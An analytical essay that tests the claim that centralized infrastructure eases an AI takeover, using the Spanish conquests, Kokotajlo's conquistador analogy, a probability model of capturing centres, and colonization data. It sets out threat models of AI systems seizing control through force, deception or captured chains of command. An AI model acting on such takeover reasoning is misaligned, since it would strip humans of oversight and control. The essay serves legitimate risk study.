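# Does centralized infrastructure make an AI takeover easier? The test of the Spanish conquests

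## Fast and slow conquests, and the argument drawn from them

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether by force, deception or a gradual transfer of power. None has happened, so people who try to judge how one might go look at historical cases in which a small group took control of a much larger society, including the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Between 1519 and 1533, two expeditions that each began with no more than about 500 Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest in the Americas. Spain then spent decades, and in places centuries, fighting much poorer peoples who had no single ruler.

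One popular explanation for the difference is centralization, meaning how much a system depends on one or a few points through which orders, power, money or data pass. The Aztec and Inca empires each had a capital and a supreme ruler that the Spaniards could seize. The Maya of Yucatán, the nomads of northern Mexico and the Mapuche of southern Chile had many rulers or hardly any. Modern countries rely on power grids, payment networks and chains of command that also run through a few points. If the empires fell quickly for that reason, an AI system that reached those points might gain control just as quickly.

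### The chronology

The table lists six conquests by the date at which each one ended.

| Society | Government | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec Empire, central Mexico | Three allied cities, with Tenochtitlan the strongest, took tribute from many subject city-states. | 1519–1521 | Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521 after a siege of eleven weeks. |
| Inca heartland, Peru | One emperor ruled from Cuzco through governors whom he appointed. | 1532–1533 | Francisco Pizarro seized the emperor Atahualpa in November 1532 and took Cuzco a year later. |
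| Northern Yucatán | Sixteen to twenty-four Maya provinces governed themselves, some more tightly than others. | 1527–1546 | Two Spanish campaigns failed. A third defeated the last alliance of provinces in 1546. |
| Chichimeca frontier, northern Mexico | Several nomadic nations lived in scattered groups, without strong leaders until the 1580s. | about 1550–1590 | Spain bought peace with food, supplies and money. |
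| Nojpetén, in the forests of Petén | The Itza Maya had a small kingdom with a capital on a lake island. | 1697 | Spanish troops took the capital in March 1697 after a brief battle. |
| Mapuche, southern Chile | Local lineages ruled themselves and followed war leaders in wartime. They had no capital. | War from about 1550; independent from the rising of 1598 | Chile occupied their land between 1861 and 1883. |

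The contrast is sharpest if one dates the conquest of an empire to the fall of its capital and every other conquest to the surrender of the last holdout. An Inca state survived at Vilcabamba, in the mountains beyond Cuzco, until 1572. Measured to the end of that last holdout, the conquest of the Incas took forty years, about twice as long as the conquest of northern Yucatán. Still, Cuzco fell within a year of Atahualpa's capture, and Spain held it from then on.

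Nojpetén does not fit the popular explanation well, because the Itza had a king and a capital yet outlasted every other independent Maya kingdom. Distance explains much of their survival. After the Itza killed the members of two Spanish parties in the 1620s, Spaniards stayed away for about seventy years. They began a road toward the lake in 1695, and the kingdom fell two years later.

The lack of a common ruler in Yucatán slowed the Spaniards, because they had no central authority to overthrow, but it also left them quarrels to exploit. The Xiu lords of Maní sided with Spain, while their old enemies, the Cocom of Sotuta, fought it.

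The Chichimeca (a contemptuous name that covered many different peoples) lived along the road that carried silver from the mines of Zacatecas to Mexico City. According to the US National Park Service, they refused to settle in towns or work willingly in the mines, and they fought by ambush. The historian Philip Wayne Powell, in *Génesis del presidio como institución fronteriza, 1569-1600*, argues that their lack of strong leaders until the 1580s made diplomacy, a favourite method of the conquistadors, almost impossible. The purchased peace came in the years after such leaders appeared, which fits his view. But he also notes that the nomads knew the ground, that the Spaniards despised and so underrated them, and that the colonial government did very little before 1568, when a new viceroy arrived and soon began to build forts along the road. The forty years of war on this frontier therefore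 reflect Spanish neglect as well as Chichimeca strength.

The Mapuche are the best evidence for the popular explanation. Dillehay (2016), in *Reflections on Araucanian/Mapuche Resilience, Independence, and Ethnomorphosis in Colonial (and Present-Day) Chile*, describes a society in which power was strong within each lineage community and among neighbouring communities, but much looser at the regional levels above. The war pushed these levels closer together but never produced a capital or seat of government. In 1641 the Spanish Crown recognized the Mapuche by treaty as a sovereign people. Dillehay quotes the historian Robert Padden, who thought that they had centralized authority enough to resist, but never to the point at which the Spaniards "could defeat and usurp it". Padden's claim is more careful than the popular one because he thought some centralization contributed to the Mapuche's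 success.

Spain was also the second empire to fail there. Country Studies' *Precolumbian Civilizations* reports that the Incas attempted conquest in 1460 and again in 1491, and built forts in Chile's Central Valley, but could not colonize the region. Two failures by different empires suggest that something about the Mapuche or their country made them hard to conquer, but don't show whether the cause was the lack of a capital, the long supply lines or the terrain.

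### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo drew a lesson for AI from three conquests of the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), which he wrote for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described the view he was arguing against, that an AI that appears in some laboratory with very little money and few resources would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

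Kokotajlo took the conquistadors as counterexamples. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and took the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace. He lost many men when the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out in 1520, but returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies. Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, had seized a chain of ports that gave Portugal a grip on Indian Ocean trade. Each commander had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the place he was attacking and faced rivals on his own side. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, and that a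 takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is therefore less implausible than people sometimes think.

Kokotajlo does not think technology alone explains these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and sailed home. He argues that the Spanish and Portuguese also had strategic and diplomatic skill, gained over decades of landing among strangers and subduing them. Neither advantage was overwhelming. By analogy, an AI takeover might need no exotic weapons, and better software for drones, cyberattack, intelligence analysis and persuasion might be enough. He also suggests that the fight could be between human factions, one of which has AI advisers who end up as its real rulers.

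The main objection from readers, including Matthew Barnett, was that epidemics had struck both empires. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories of the conquests. His strongest evidence is Albuquerque, who succeeded without help from plague or civil war. But Albuquerque set out to hold ports and never tried to govern the empires behind them. The two men in the essay who took over whole empires did so during epidemics, so the objection still largely applies to the cases that most resemble a takeover.

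Kokotajlo gave a fuller account of conquest in the talk, where he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." The conqueror offers himself as a better "Schelling point" than his rivals, meaning an option people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. He beats one opponent, gains allies from the victory and uses them against the next, and some rivals join him without a fight. The Spaniards therefore never had to defeat a whole empire at once. In this account, divisions among the people under attack matter a great deal. Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, who resented Aztec power, at least as much as he needed Moctezuma.

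Kokotajlo's essay does not use centralization to explain the conquests, and its choice of cases could not show whether centralization mattered. Its three examples are two empires and a chain of ports, all of which Europeans took within a few years, though Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance in Peru to 1572. Kokotajlo, who begins by saying "I am not a historian," denies cherry-picking because, he argues, the conquistadors did not have a few successes among many failures. When a listener asked about failed conquistadors, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered and starved, and said that the Americas had no other major empires.

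That answer leaves out the most relevant failures. Maya warriors at Champotón inflicted heavy losses on Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's expedition in 1517 and forced it back to Cuba. Francisco de Montejo twice gave up the attempt to hold Yucatán. In 1598 the Mapuche killed the governor of Chile and almost all the Spaniards with him, and Spain lost seven towns in the uprising that followed. The successes still show that a small force with modest advantages can win, but any estimate of how often it wins, and against what kind of society, must include these defeats.

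### The claim about leaderless societies

*The Starfish and the Spider* (2006), a business book by Ori Brafman and Rod Beckstrom, popularized the idea that societies without leaders resist conquest better. It sorts organizations into spiders, which die when they lose their head, and starfish, which can regrow a lost arm. According to Movements' *Aztec collapse*, a blog post that summarizes the opening chapter, the Spanish conquered the Aztecs and the Incas in two years, but then the Apaches, who had no towns or pyramids, held them off for 200 years.

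The history in that summary is loose. It has Cortés killing Moctezuma and then surrounding the city, but Moctezuma died in 1520, almost a year before the siege, and the Spaniards spent the time between recovering from defeat and gathering allies. It also has Spain controlling the whole continent by the 1680s, when both the Itza and the Mapuche were still independent. The comparison is a larger problem, because the Apaches differed from the Aztecs in nearly everything that could affect a conquest. They lived far from the centres of Spanish power, moved often, and had no cities to loot and no large farming population to exact tribute from. Their long resistance fits the theory that leaderless societies are hard to defeat, but it fits equally well with the theory that Spain had little reason to try as hard.

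A version about the Maya avoids some of these difficulties, because the Maya were settled farmers with towns, nobles and taxes. *What Mayan Civilization Can Teach Us about Secession and Decentralization*, an article on Mises Wire, a libertarian site that argues for smaller states, credits the long Maya resistance to their many small polities. Unlike the Apache story, it also points to people's ability to leave. Many Maya deserted towns under Spanish rule and moved to independent settlements in the east and south of the peninsula, so a Spanish victory in one province did not give Spain control of its population. The article also concedes that where the Maya had working governments, Spain placed itself above them and used them to collect tribute. This weakens its case, because it suggests that a small state can be as useful to a conqueror as a large one.

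### The argument in steps

Kokotajlo's essay is about AI and leaves centralization out. The popular claim is about centralization and leaves AI out. Together they give an argument that runs as follows:

1. The Aztec and Inca empires fell faster than other societies in the Americas because they were centralized.
2. Modern infrastructure is centralized in the same sense.
3. An AI that seized the centres of modern infrastructure would gain from them as Spain gained from the centres of the empires.
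4. Therefore centralization makes an AI takeover easier.

Premise 1 is a causal claim, and the six cases in the table support it only weakly. The two empires were also rich and densely populated, they suffered epidemics during or just before the Spanish attack, and their farmers already paid tribute to a distant ruler. Any of these could have sped up the conquest, and most tend to occur together with a capital and an emperor. To isolate the effect of centralization, we would want to compare a centralized and a decentralized society that faced the same attacker under similar conditions. The Maya come closest, but their evidence is mixed because the best organized of their late kingdoms was the last to fall.

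The phrase "in the same sense" in premise 2 needs care. The Inca empire and a power grid both fit the definition of centralization given above, because each depends on a few points to work. But the Inca empire depended on a person whom others were used to obeying, while a grid depends on control rooms and large substations, to which nobody owes loyalty. If the Incas fell because their subjects and generals kept obeying a captured emperor, the lesson applies much better to ministries and armies than to transformers.

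Premise 3 depends on the difference between disabling a system, which stops it from working, and commanding it, which makes it work for whoever has seized it. An attacker who blacks out a city has disabled its grid. Commanding the grid would mean deciding which districts get electricity and having the operators carry out those decisions. Pizarro needed command, and he had it for some months because people still obeyed Atahualpa's orders during his captivity. A takeover also needs command of something, because it requires lasting control. Disabling a grid could weaken people who might resist, but it would also cut the power to any AI that runs on the same supply.

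An "easier" takeover could be a faster one or one that is more likely to succeed. The conquests are mainly evidence about speed, because each of the six societies in the table eventually came under the rule of Spain or of a state that succeeded it, the Mapuche almost three centuries after the rising of 1598. Their history can show that decentralized peoples held out for longer, but how much they gained from the extra time is a separate question.

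## How capturing a centre passed control to Spain

Pizarro's men left the fullest record of what a captor could do with a captive ruler. In *Reports on the Discovery of Peru*, Markham translated the account of Francisco de Xeres, Pizarro's secretary, and the journal of Miguel de Astete, an inspector who travelled with Pizarro's brother Hernando. Their claims that the Incas obeyed gladly deserve some suspicion, because both men wrote for Spanish readers who would think better of the conquest if the Incas had submitted willingly. Their reports of food, porters and loads of gold are easier to believe, because Xeres himself sailed home to Seville in 1534 with some of the gold.

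### Orders from a prisoner

When Pizarro arrived, the Inca empire was coming out of a civil war between Atahualpa, whose base was Quito in the north, and his half-brother Huascar, who ruled from Cuzco. Atahualpa's generals had just taken Cuzco and captured Huascar.

On 16 November 1532 Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards in the square of Cajamarca, a town in the northern highlands, on a litter carried by chiefs. Pizarro's soldiers, hidden in the buildings around the square, rushed out, killed the bearers and dragged him down. Xeres writes that the fight lasted about half an hour and left two thousand of Atahualpa's people dead, and that none of them raised a weapon against a Spaniard. He puts the whole army at thirty thousand or more, so most of it survived, but it did not come back to free the emperor.

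Chiefs, some of whom ruled thirty thousand people, came to Cajamarca to pay their respects to Atahualpa. They kissed his hands and feet, and he received them without looking at them. When Pizarro asked about rumours that troops were gathering, Atahualpa replied that no one in the land "would move without his permission". The boast put him in danger because it made him answerable for any attack.

Atahualpa offered to buy his freedom by filling a room 22 feet long and 17 wide with gold to one and a half times a man's height, then twice over with silver. According to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, he thought the Spaniards would leave once he had paid them. Relay runners could carry his orders to Cuzco in five days, although a porter with a load needed forty. He told his generals there to send two thousand laden porters, and hundreds of loads had reached Cajamarca before Pizarro sent any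 Spaniard to Cuzco. According to World History Encyclopedia, the collection took eight months, during which Atahualpa went on running his empire.

Spaniards could also travel under Atahualpa's protection. In January 1533 Hernando Pizarro left Cajamarca with twenty horsemen and a few men with early firearms to fetch the treasure of Pachacamac, a famous oracle on the coast. Astete's journal records the route village by village. Almost everywhere, the local lord fed the party and supplied porters for the next stage. The people of Huaraz had two hundred llamas penned up for them, and at one river the keepers opened a bridge that they normally reserved for lords. The people had run away from only one village. Chalcuchima, one of Atahualpa's two leading generals, was nearby with what Astete took to be 55,000 men, but he did not attack. Hernando sent him messages about Atahualpa's captivity and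 the governor's impatience, and Chalcuchima then went with the Spaniards to Cajamarca, where he too became a prisoner.

The command Pizarro gained by capturing Atahualpa had limits. The attendants at Pachacamac handed over a little gold and said they had no more, although there were signs that someone had recently removed a great deal. Atahualpa also pursued his own ends. Pizarro wanted Huascar alive, but Huascar's guards killed him on the road. Atahualpa first denied that his brother was dead, then said his captains had acted without his knowledge. Markham's notes follow later chroniclers who thought Atahualpa gave the order himself. Atahualpa also persuaded Pizarro to let him chain up the keeper of the Pachacamac oracle, who had foretold that the Spaniards would all die. Pizarro didn't know the language or the country, and could do little to check what his prisoner's messengers said once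 they had left.

*An Account of the Conquest of Peru* (translated in 1917), by Pizarro's next secretary, Pedro Sancho, describes how the arrangement ended. Pizarro announced that Atahualpa had kept his promise, but refused to release him because so many soldiers "feared and obeyed him, prisoner though he was". Soon afterwards Pizarro had Atahualpa strangled on the charge of summoning an army from Quito. Sancho's translator warns that Pizarro inspired this account to regain the Spanish emperor's favour, so it is poor evidence of a plot. Pizarro's fear still makes sense, since a prisoner who could order gold from Cuzco could also order a rescue.

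### A ruler of the captor's choosing

Pizarro at once called together the chiefs who were in Cajamarca and gave them a new emperor, Atahualpa's brother Túpac Huallpa. According to Sancho, he did this because the people were used to obeying and paying tribute to a single lord. Without one, each chief would "rise up with his own lordship", and the Spaniards would have to work hard to win them over. Pizarro was evidently making the centralization argument himself. He thought one compliant emperor would save him the work of subduing many chiefs, and he took care to keep the office filled.

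The chiefs said they would obey Túpac Huallpa or anyone else Pizarro chose. The ceremony followed Inca custom. Each chief offered the new ruler a white plume as a sign of vassalage, and Pizarro let Túpac Huallpa withdraw to fast, as his ancestors had done. Túpac Huallpa then passed a plume to Pizarro. A secretary wrote down the names and lands of about fifty chiefs, which gave the Spaniards a list of the chiefs they now claimed to rule.

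The new emperor died of an illness on the march to Cuzco, and the chiefs disagreed about who should follow him. Chalcuchima wanted a son of Atahualpa, while others wanted a man from Cuzco. Pizarro encouraged both sides, telling the others to send for their candidate and privately assuring Chalcuchima that he loved Atahualpa's son. He later had Chalcuchima burned alive for helping the enemy.

Outside Cuzco, a better candidate for emperor came to Pizarro. Manco, a young son of the emperor who had ruled before the civil war, was hiding from Atahualpa's troops and wanted help to drive them out. Pizarro entered Cuzco on 15 November 1533 and soon made Manco emperor. According to Sancho, Pizarro hurried so that the lords would not go home to their distant provinces and the people would not join the army from Quito or "organize themselves into bands".

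Manco then supplied more soldiers and labourers than Pizarro's few hundred men could have raised by force. He raised more than 5,000 soldiers in four days, and later 10,000 in eight. The following season he marched with fifty Spanish horsemen and, by Sancho's count, 24,000 warriors. They came to a flooded river where someone had burned the bridge, and in twenty days Manco's men hung a new one more than 370 feet long. Sancho admits that the Spaniards could not have built it without Manco's men.

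The Spaniards also drew supplies from an existing system. At Cajamarca they found houses stacked to the roof with cloth, which Atahualpa's officials had stored for his army. The soldiers took what they wanted, and Xeres thought the piles hardly shrank.

But only part of the empire obeyed. Atahualpa's other leading general, Quisquis, had done nothing against the Spaniards while Atahualpa lived, but he fought them after the execution. At Jauja, on the road to Cuzco, his side burned half the town and its stores to keep them from the Spaniards. The people of Jauja hated the army from Quito and pointed out its hidden soldiers so that the Spaniards would kill them, but they wavered when the army returned in strength. Those who obeyed Pizarro's emperors were on the losing side of a civil war, and they obeyed because they wanted the other side gone.

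The Inca state obeyed Pizarro only as long as Manco cooperated. Manco's authority had brought Pizarro soldiers and bridge-builders, but Kokotajlo recounts how Manco escaped and used that authority to lead a rising against him. Manco destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and he withdrew to the mountains as his followers lost heart.

### What happened in Mexico

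Cortés had tried to rule through a captive emperor thirteen years earlier and failed. In Kokotajlo's summary, he governed Tenochtitlan indirectly through Moctezuma until he had to leave to fight the Spaniards sent to arrest him. He left 200 men to guard the emperor, and while he was away the city began to rise against them. Cortés still held Moctezuma when he returned, but the people no longer obeyed their emperor. They made Moctezuma's brother Cuitláhuac their ruler and drove the Spaniards out.

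Cortés therefore took Mexico by besieging and destroying its capital, not by capturing its ruler, and the siege required an army. Kokotajlo puts the native share of that army at 98 percent. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, denies that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Publishers Weekly's review of the book concludes from it that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives.

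Tlaxcala, a city-state east of Tenochtitlan that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, did more for Cortés than any other ally. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo describes how the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them. They provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the terrain, food and refuge.

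The Spaniards and the Tlaxcalans both later shaped the record to win rewards. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, an article in a student journal, explains that the Spaniards deliberately understated the native forces in statements of their services, and that the Tlaxcalans answered with a pictorial history in which they rescue the wounded Cortés during the siege. It is hard to tell from such claims whether they did rescue him.

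Carballo also explains why so many allies were available. Tenochtitlan ruled indirectly, taxing the cities it had beaten without trying to run their politics, religion or economies. These cities kept their own rulers and soldiers, and often held a grudge. Indirect rule also meant that capturing the Aztec centre gave a conqueror less control than capturing the Inca one. A conqueror who took Tenochtitlan could claim its tribute, but he didn't gain an Aztec governor in every province.

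The control Spain did gain was local. In the discussion that followed Kokotajlo's talk, one reader pointed out that the conquistadors left most native power structures intact in the first years. They did not speak the languages, so they worked through local nobles and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. In the parts of the region that the Aztecs had conquered, one empire replaced another. This is a forum comment, not a historian's study, but the later history of Tlaxcala is consistent with it. Oxford University Press reports that Tlaxcala bargained for a semi-autonomous status as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, and that its men went on fighting in Spanish wars from Central America to the present-day southwestern United States.

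### Where there was little to take over

Before he climbed to Cajamarca, Pizarro spent more than a year on the coast, dealing with chiefs one at a time. In Markham's translation, he boasts to Atahualpa that he had captured and pardoned the chief of an island, and had done the same with the chiefs of Tumbes and Chilimasa. These pardons secured very little. When a Spanish ship later stopped at Tumbes looking for Pizarro, the chief would not tell its crew where he was and did not show them the letter Pizarro had left with him. Capturing a chief on the coast gained Pizarro poor control of one valley at most, while capturing Atahualpa at Cajamarca gained him safe passage over hundreds of miles.

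Spain had to work in that slower way in Yucatán, where an alliance with the Xiu did not bind anyone else. Each province that submitted did at least have nobles who could collect tribute.

The Chichimeca gave the Spanish much less to take over. Their nomadic bands had no storehouses and no farmers accustomed to paying a lord, and a peace with one band did not bind the others. Spain finally bought peace, paying the Chichimeca instead of collecting tribute from them. Among the Mapuche, the death or surrender of one war leader did not end the war.

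Centralization therefore helped Spain in two ways. Where there was a supreme ruler, one capture could affect the whole country. A country was also worth holding if its people already paid tribute, whether to an emperor or to a town lord. These two conditions did not always occur together, since the Maya provinces had tribute but no supreme ruler.

### When capture transfers control

Three conditions account for where capture worked and where it failed.

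Capturing a centre passes control only if people obey the office, whoever holds it and however he came to hold it. The chiefs at Cajamarca did so when they agreed to accept any emperor Pizarro named. Quisquis did not, because he was loyal to Atahualpa and the party from Quito. People in Tenochtitlan obeyed Moctezuma for some months after Cortés seized him, but stopped while he was still emperor and still a captive.

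Capturing a centre passes control only if no rival centre is ready to take over. Atahualpa's own generals had already captured Huascar, the obvious rival, and Huascar's death in captivity left nobody of equal standing. The people of Tenochtitlan had Cuitláhuac ready to take over. Manco became a rival as soon as he escaped, so a captor who rules through a captive has to keep hold of him.

The captor must also be able to issue orders in the accepted form. Pizarro could not have sent for the gold of Cuzco in his own name. The order had to come from Atahualpa and travel with his runners, and the later emperors had to receive the plume and keep the fast. The accepted form did not guarantee obedience, however. Cortés could still have Moctezuma speak to the crowd in 1520, but by then the crowd no longer obeyed him. In a modern organization the accepted form may be a password or a signed message,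 and someone who stole one would not need a captive. The people who received the order might still refuse to carry it out, or stop obeying after a time.

These conditions come from a handful of episodes, so their fit with those episodes doesn't prove them. But they do make premise 3 of the argument more precise. Seizing a centre gives command of a system if the people or machines below it keep accepting its orders, if nobody else can issue competing ones, and if the attacker knows what a valid order looks like. An attacker who meets only some of these conditions may still disable the system, as Cortés disabled Aztec rule by destroying the city.

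### The arithmetic of one centre and many

A simple probability model shows how much the number of centres matters. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 chance of taking control of any centre it attacks.

If an attacker has a 0.5 chance of taking any one centre, a society with a single centre falls half the time. If the society has an independent standby, such as a second capital with its own leaders, the attacker must take both, and the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If there are ten independent units and the attacker needs them all, the chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent.

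But an attacker may not need to capture all ten units. Suppose any six would give it enough resources to control the rest. The ten attempts can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways. The attacker takes exactly six units in 210 of them, seven in 120, eight in 45, nine in 10 and all ten in 1. That makes 386 ways to succeed, or a chance of about 38 percent, so most of the protection is gone even though the society is as decentralized as before.

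The same sums for a weaker and a stronger attacker give a wider range.

| What the attacker must take | Chance per unit 0.3 | Chance per unit 0.5 | Chance per unit 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only centre | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| A centre and its standby | 9% | 25% | 81% |
| All ten units | less than 0.001% | 0.1% | 35% |
| Any six of ten units | 5% | 38% | 99.8% |

Spreading control over ten units helps the defender a great deal against a weak attacker, even if capturing six is enough to win. It makes the defender worse off against a very strong attacker, who can fail four times and still win, whereas one failure against a single centre is final. The number of units needed to win matters as much as the total. If five of the ten were enough, an attacker with even odds of capturing each unit would win 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent against one centre.

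Spain seldom needed to control everyone. It governed northern Yucatán for 150 years while the Itza stayed independent in the forest to the south, and it could move its silver as long as the Chichimeca didn't attack the road. The 0.1 percent figure therefore applies only to a conqueror who needs total control, which none in these cases did. An attacker trying to take over humanity's whole future might come closer to needing it, but even then, one who controlled a large enough share could wear down the rest.

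The model assumes that the attempts are independent, that the odds are the same for every unit, and that the attacker gets one attempt at each. None of these assumptions held in the conquests.

Independence did not protect separate societies, because each Spanish success supplied men for the next. Cortés beat the Tlaxcalans in battle and then marched with them, and the Xiu fought beside the Spaniards against their neighbours. Epidemics also weakened many societies at once. A flaw shared by many separate modern systems could likewise weaken them all at once and make them almost as easy to take over as a single system.

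The odds differed because distance protected some societies, such as the Itza, and old quarrels exposed others.

Attackers also tried again after failing, as in Yucatán, where Montejo failed twice before the third campaign succeeded. If an attacker has even odds at each attempt and can make three, its chance of taking any one unit rises from 50 percent to 87.5 percent, and its chance of taking all ten rises from 0.1 percent to about 26 percent. How much this matters depends on whether the attacks come one after another, so that defenders can learn between them, or all at once.

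The 0.5 is also the probability of gaining control, not just of seizing a person or a building. Cortés seized Moctezuma, but counting that as a win would wrongly date the conquest of Mexico to 1519. If an attacker seizes a centre 80 percent of the time but people go on obeying it in only 60 percent of those cases, the model should use 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A society can lower that number without adding centres by making its people less likely to follow orders from a captured one.

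## Whether centralized societies fell faster in other conquests

If the Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly because they were centralized, other centralized societies should have fallen quickly too. Between the 1460s and the 1930s, Western European powers took over much of the world, and the societies they met ranged from small bands of foragers to states older than their own. On the whole, places with a long history of states became colonies later than other places, or not at all.

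### The cross-country evidence

The economists Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016), in *Who was colonized and when?*, found that non-European societies with longer histories of farming and statehood, and with more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to be colonized and tended to be colonized later if they were. The figures below come from their 2012 working paper, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, which reported the same pattern.

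The working paper covers 111 countries, which hold about 95 percent of the world's population outside Europe. Western European powers colonized 92 of them at some point. The other 19 include China, Japan, Iran, Turkey and Thailand.

Ertan and colleagues measured early statehood with an index covering the years 1 to 1500. For each half century, it multiplies three scores. The first records whether the territory of the present country had a government above the tribal level. The second is 1 if that government was local and 0.5 if outsiders imposed it. The third is lower if the state ruled only part of the territory or shared it with other states. Earlier half centuries count for slightly less, and the total runs from 0 to 1.

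They then estimated how this index affected whether a country became a colony and, if it did, when. Both estimates control for the country's distance from Europe by sea and land, its distance from the equator, and how well its climate suits malaria. Even without these controls, the averages show a strong pattern.

| Average for each group | Colonized before 1842 | Colonized in 1842 or later | Never colonized |
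|---|---|---|---|
| State history (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Technology in 1500 (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Years of farming before 2000 | about 3,100 | about 4,100 | about 7,000 |

After accounting for the other factors, the effect of state history is moderate. A country whose index was higher by 0.32, one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread), had about half the odds of becoming a colony. That would lower the sample's average risk of 83 percent to about 71 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and if state history had no effect, chance would produce an estimate this large somewhat less than one time in ten.

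The effect on timing is clearer. For a country that would otherwise have become a colony around 1770, the same increase in state history delayed colonization by about 40 years. A climate one standard deviation more favorable to malaria delayed it by about 95 years, although malaria had no clear effect on whether a country became a colony at all.

These results contradict the idea that states were easier to conquer, but they don't show that having a state protected people. Countries with old states also tended to have advanced technology and a long history of farming. When Ertan and colleagues put all three measures into one estimate, state history no longer had a clear effect on whether or when a country was colonized. Only farming history clearly affected whether a country became a colony, and only technology clearly affected when. Ertan and colleagues also group the Incas and Aztecs, who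 had states but no steel weapons, with the stateless peoples of the Americas as societies that Europeans could easily dominate.

The study is also a poor test of speed, because its dates miss the slow conquests that inspired the popular explanation. It dates colonization from the first year in which a European power effectively ruled at least a fifth of the present country's territory. Chile therefore counts as colonized from 1540, although the Mapuche stayed independent for most of the next three centuries. Guatemala counts from 1524, 173 years before Spain took Nojpetén.

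The index also doesn't directly measure centralization. A state can cover a whole country while its ruler shares power with nobles, councils or provincial lords. In *A Precolonial Paradox?*, Wilfahrt collected data on nineteenth-century African states and sorted them by type, including how concentrated their power was. She found that a history of statehood increased civil conflict only where power had been highly concentrated. Although she studied the later effects of these states, her result is a good reason to distinguish having a state from having a single centre of power.

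### Pairs from Africa

Nigeria gives a closer comparison, because Britain conquered two very different societies there at about the same time. In the north, the Sokoto Caliphate was a Muslim empire of some thirty emirates, whose emirs owed allegiance to a caliph. British-led troops took Kano, its main commercial city, in February 1903 and Sokoto in March. The caliph fled and died in battle that July, but the British had already installed a successor. They then governed through the emirs, and the new ruler sided with them against a rising near Sokoto in 1906.

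Most Igbo communities in the southeast governed themselves through assemblies and elders, with no ruler above a group of villages. In the winter of 1901–1902 a British expedition destroyed the oracle at Arochukwu, which had influence across much of the region. That did not give Britain control of the villages, and armed patrols were still going from district to district a decade later. The British appointed "warrant chiefs" to rule through, many of them in places that had never had chiefs. In 1929 thousands of women rose against the system.

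France had a similar experience with the Baule of central Côte d'Ivoire, who had no ruler able to submit for everyone. France made Côte d'Ivoire a colony in 1893, but its troops were still fighting the Baule around 1910.

These cases support the popular explanation better than the Apaches do, since in Nigeria the same attacker used the same weapons in the same decade. But the north and south differed in other ways. Cavalry and columns of troops could move more easily across the northern savanna than through the southern forest. Sokoto was already losing its outer emirates before 1903, and the emirs did little to help one another. Samori Touré also ruled a centralized state, further west, but he fought the French from 1882 until they captured him in 1898. He lasted that long partly by moving his state eastward, away from their advance.

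Africa's many small polities gave it poor protection against colonial conquest, and by 1914 European powers held almost all of the continent. According to *Africa as a Success Story*, a study of precolonial politics, Africa probably had 45,000 independent polities in 1880, of which at most 2 percent were states. The study argues that African societies deliberately organized themselves to prevent centralization. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, also titled *Africa as a Success Story* (2026), lists vulnerability to colonial expansion among the unintended results, because small polities were militarily weak and open to divide and rule.

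### States that stayed independent

Ethiopia was the main exception. When Italy invaded, the emperor Menelik II called on lords from across the country, and in March 1896 an army of roughly 100,000 defeated fewer than 20,000 Italian-led troops at Adwa. Central government helped Ethiopia win, since thousands of separate villages probably could not have assembled such a force. Italy invaded again in 1935 and took the capital the next year, but this did not end the war. Ethiopians in the countryside kept fighting until they and British forces restored the emperor Haile Selassie in 1941.

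Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent without a major military victory. Its kings signed unequal treaties, gave up outlying territory to France and Britain, and tightened Bangkok's control over the provinces. Having a government that could make such concessions for the whole country helped, but so did Siam's position between British and French colonies, because each empire preferred having Siam there to sharing a border with the other. As Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay note, the published version of the cross-country study does not count Thailand as colonized.

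Japan was less centralized in 1853, when American warships arrived to demand that it open its ports. Some 260 lords then ran their own domains under a shogun. A new government abolished the domains in 1871, so Japan's strong central state was partly a response to the threat. Japan was also far from Europe and well away from the equator, and Ertan and colleagues estimate that both conditions made colonization less likely.

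### Harder to beat, quicker to take over

Centralized states can be harder to beat but fall faster once beaten. A single government can raise a large army, buy weapons and negotiate. If it loses, the winner may gain its capital, officials and taxes, provided that people keep obeying. A society of many villages is easier to beat in any one battle, but no single battle defeats all the villages.

A list of conquests can mislead when it leaves out the societies that nobody conquered. In a hypothetical example, an empire attacks ten centralized and ten decentralized societies. It defeats four of the centralized ones, each within a year, and nine of the decentralized ones, each after twenty years. Among the defeated societies, the centralized ones fall at least twenty times as fast, but after twenty years six of the centralized societies are still independent, compared with one of the decentralized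 ones.

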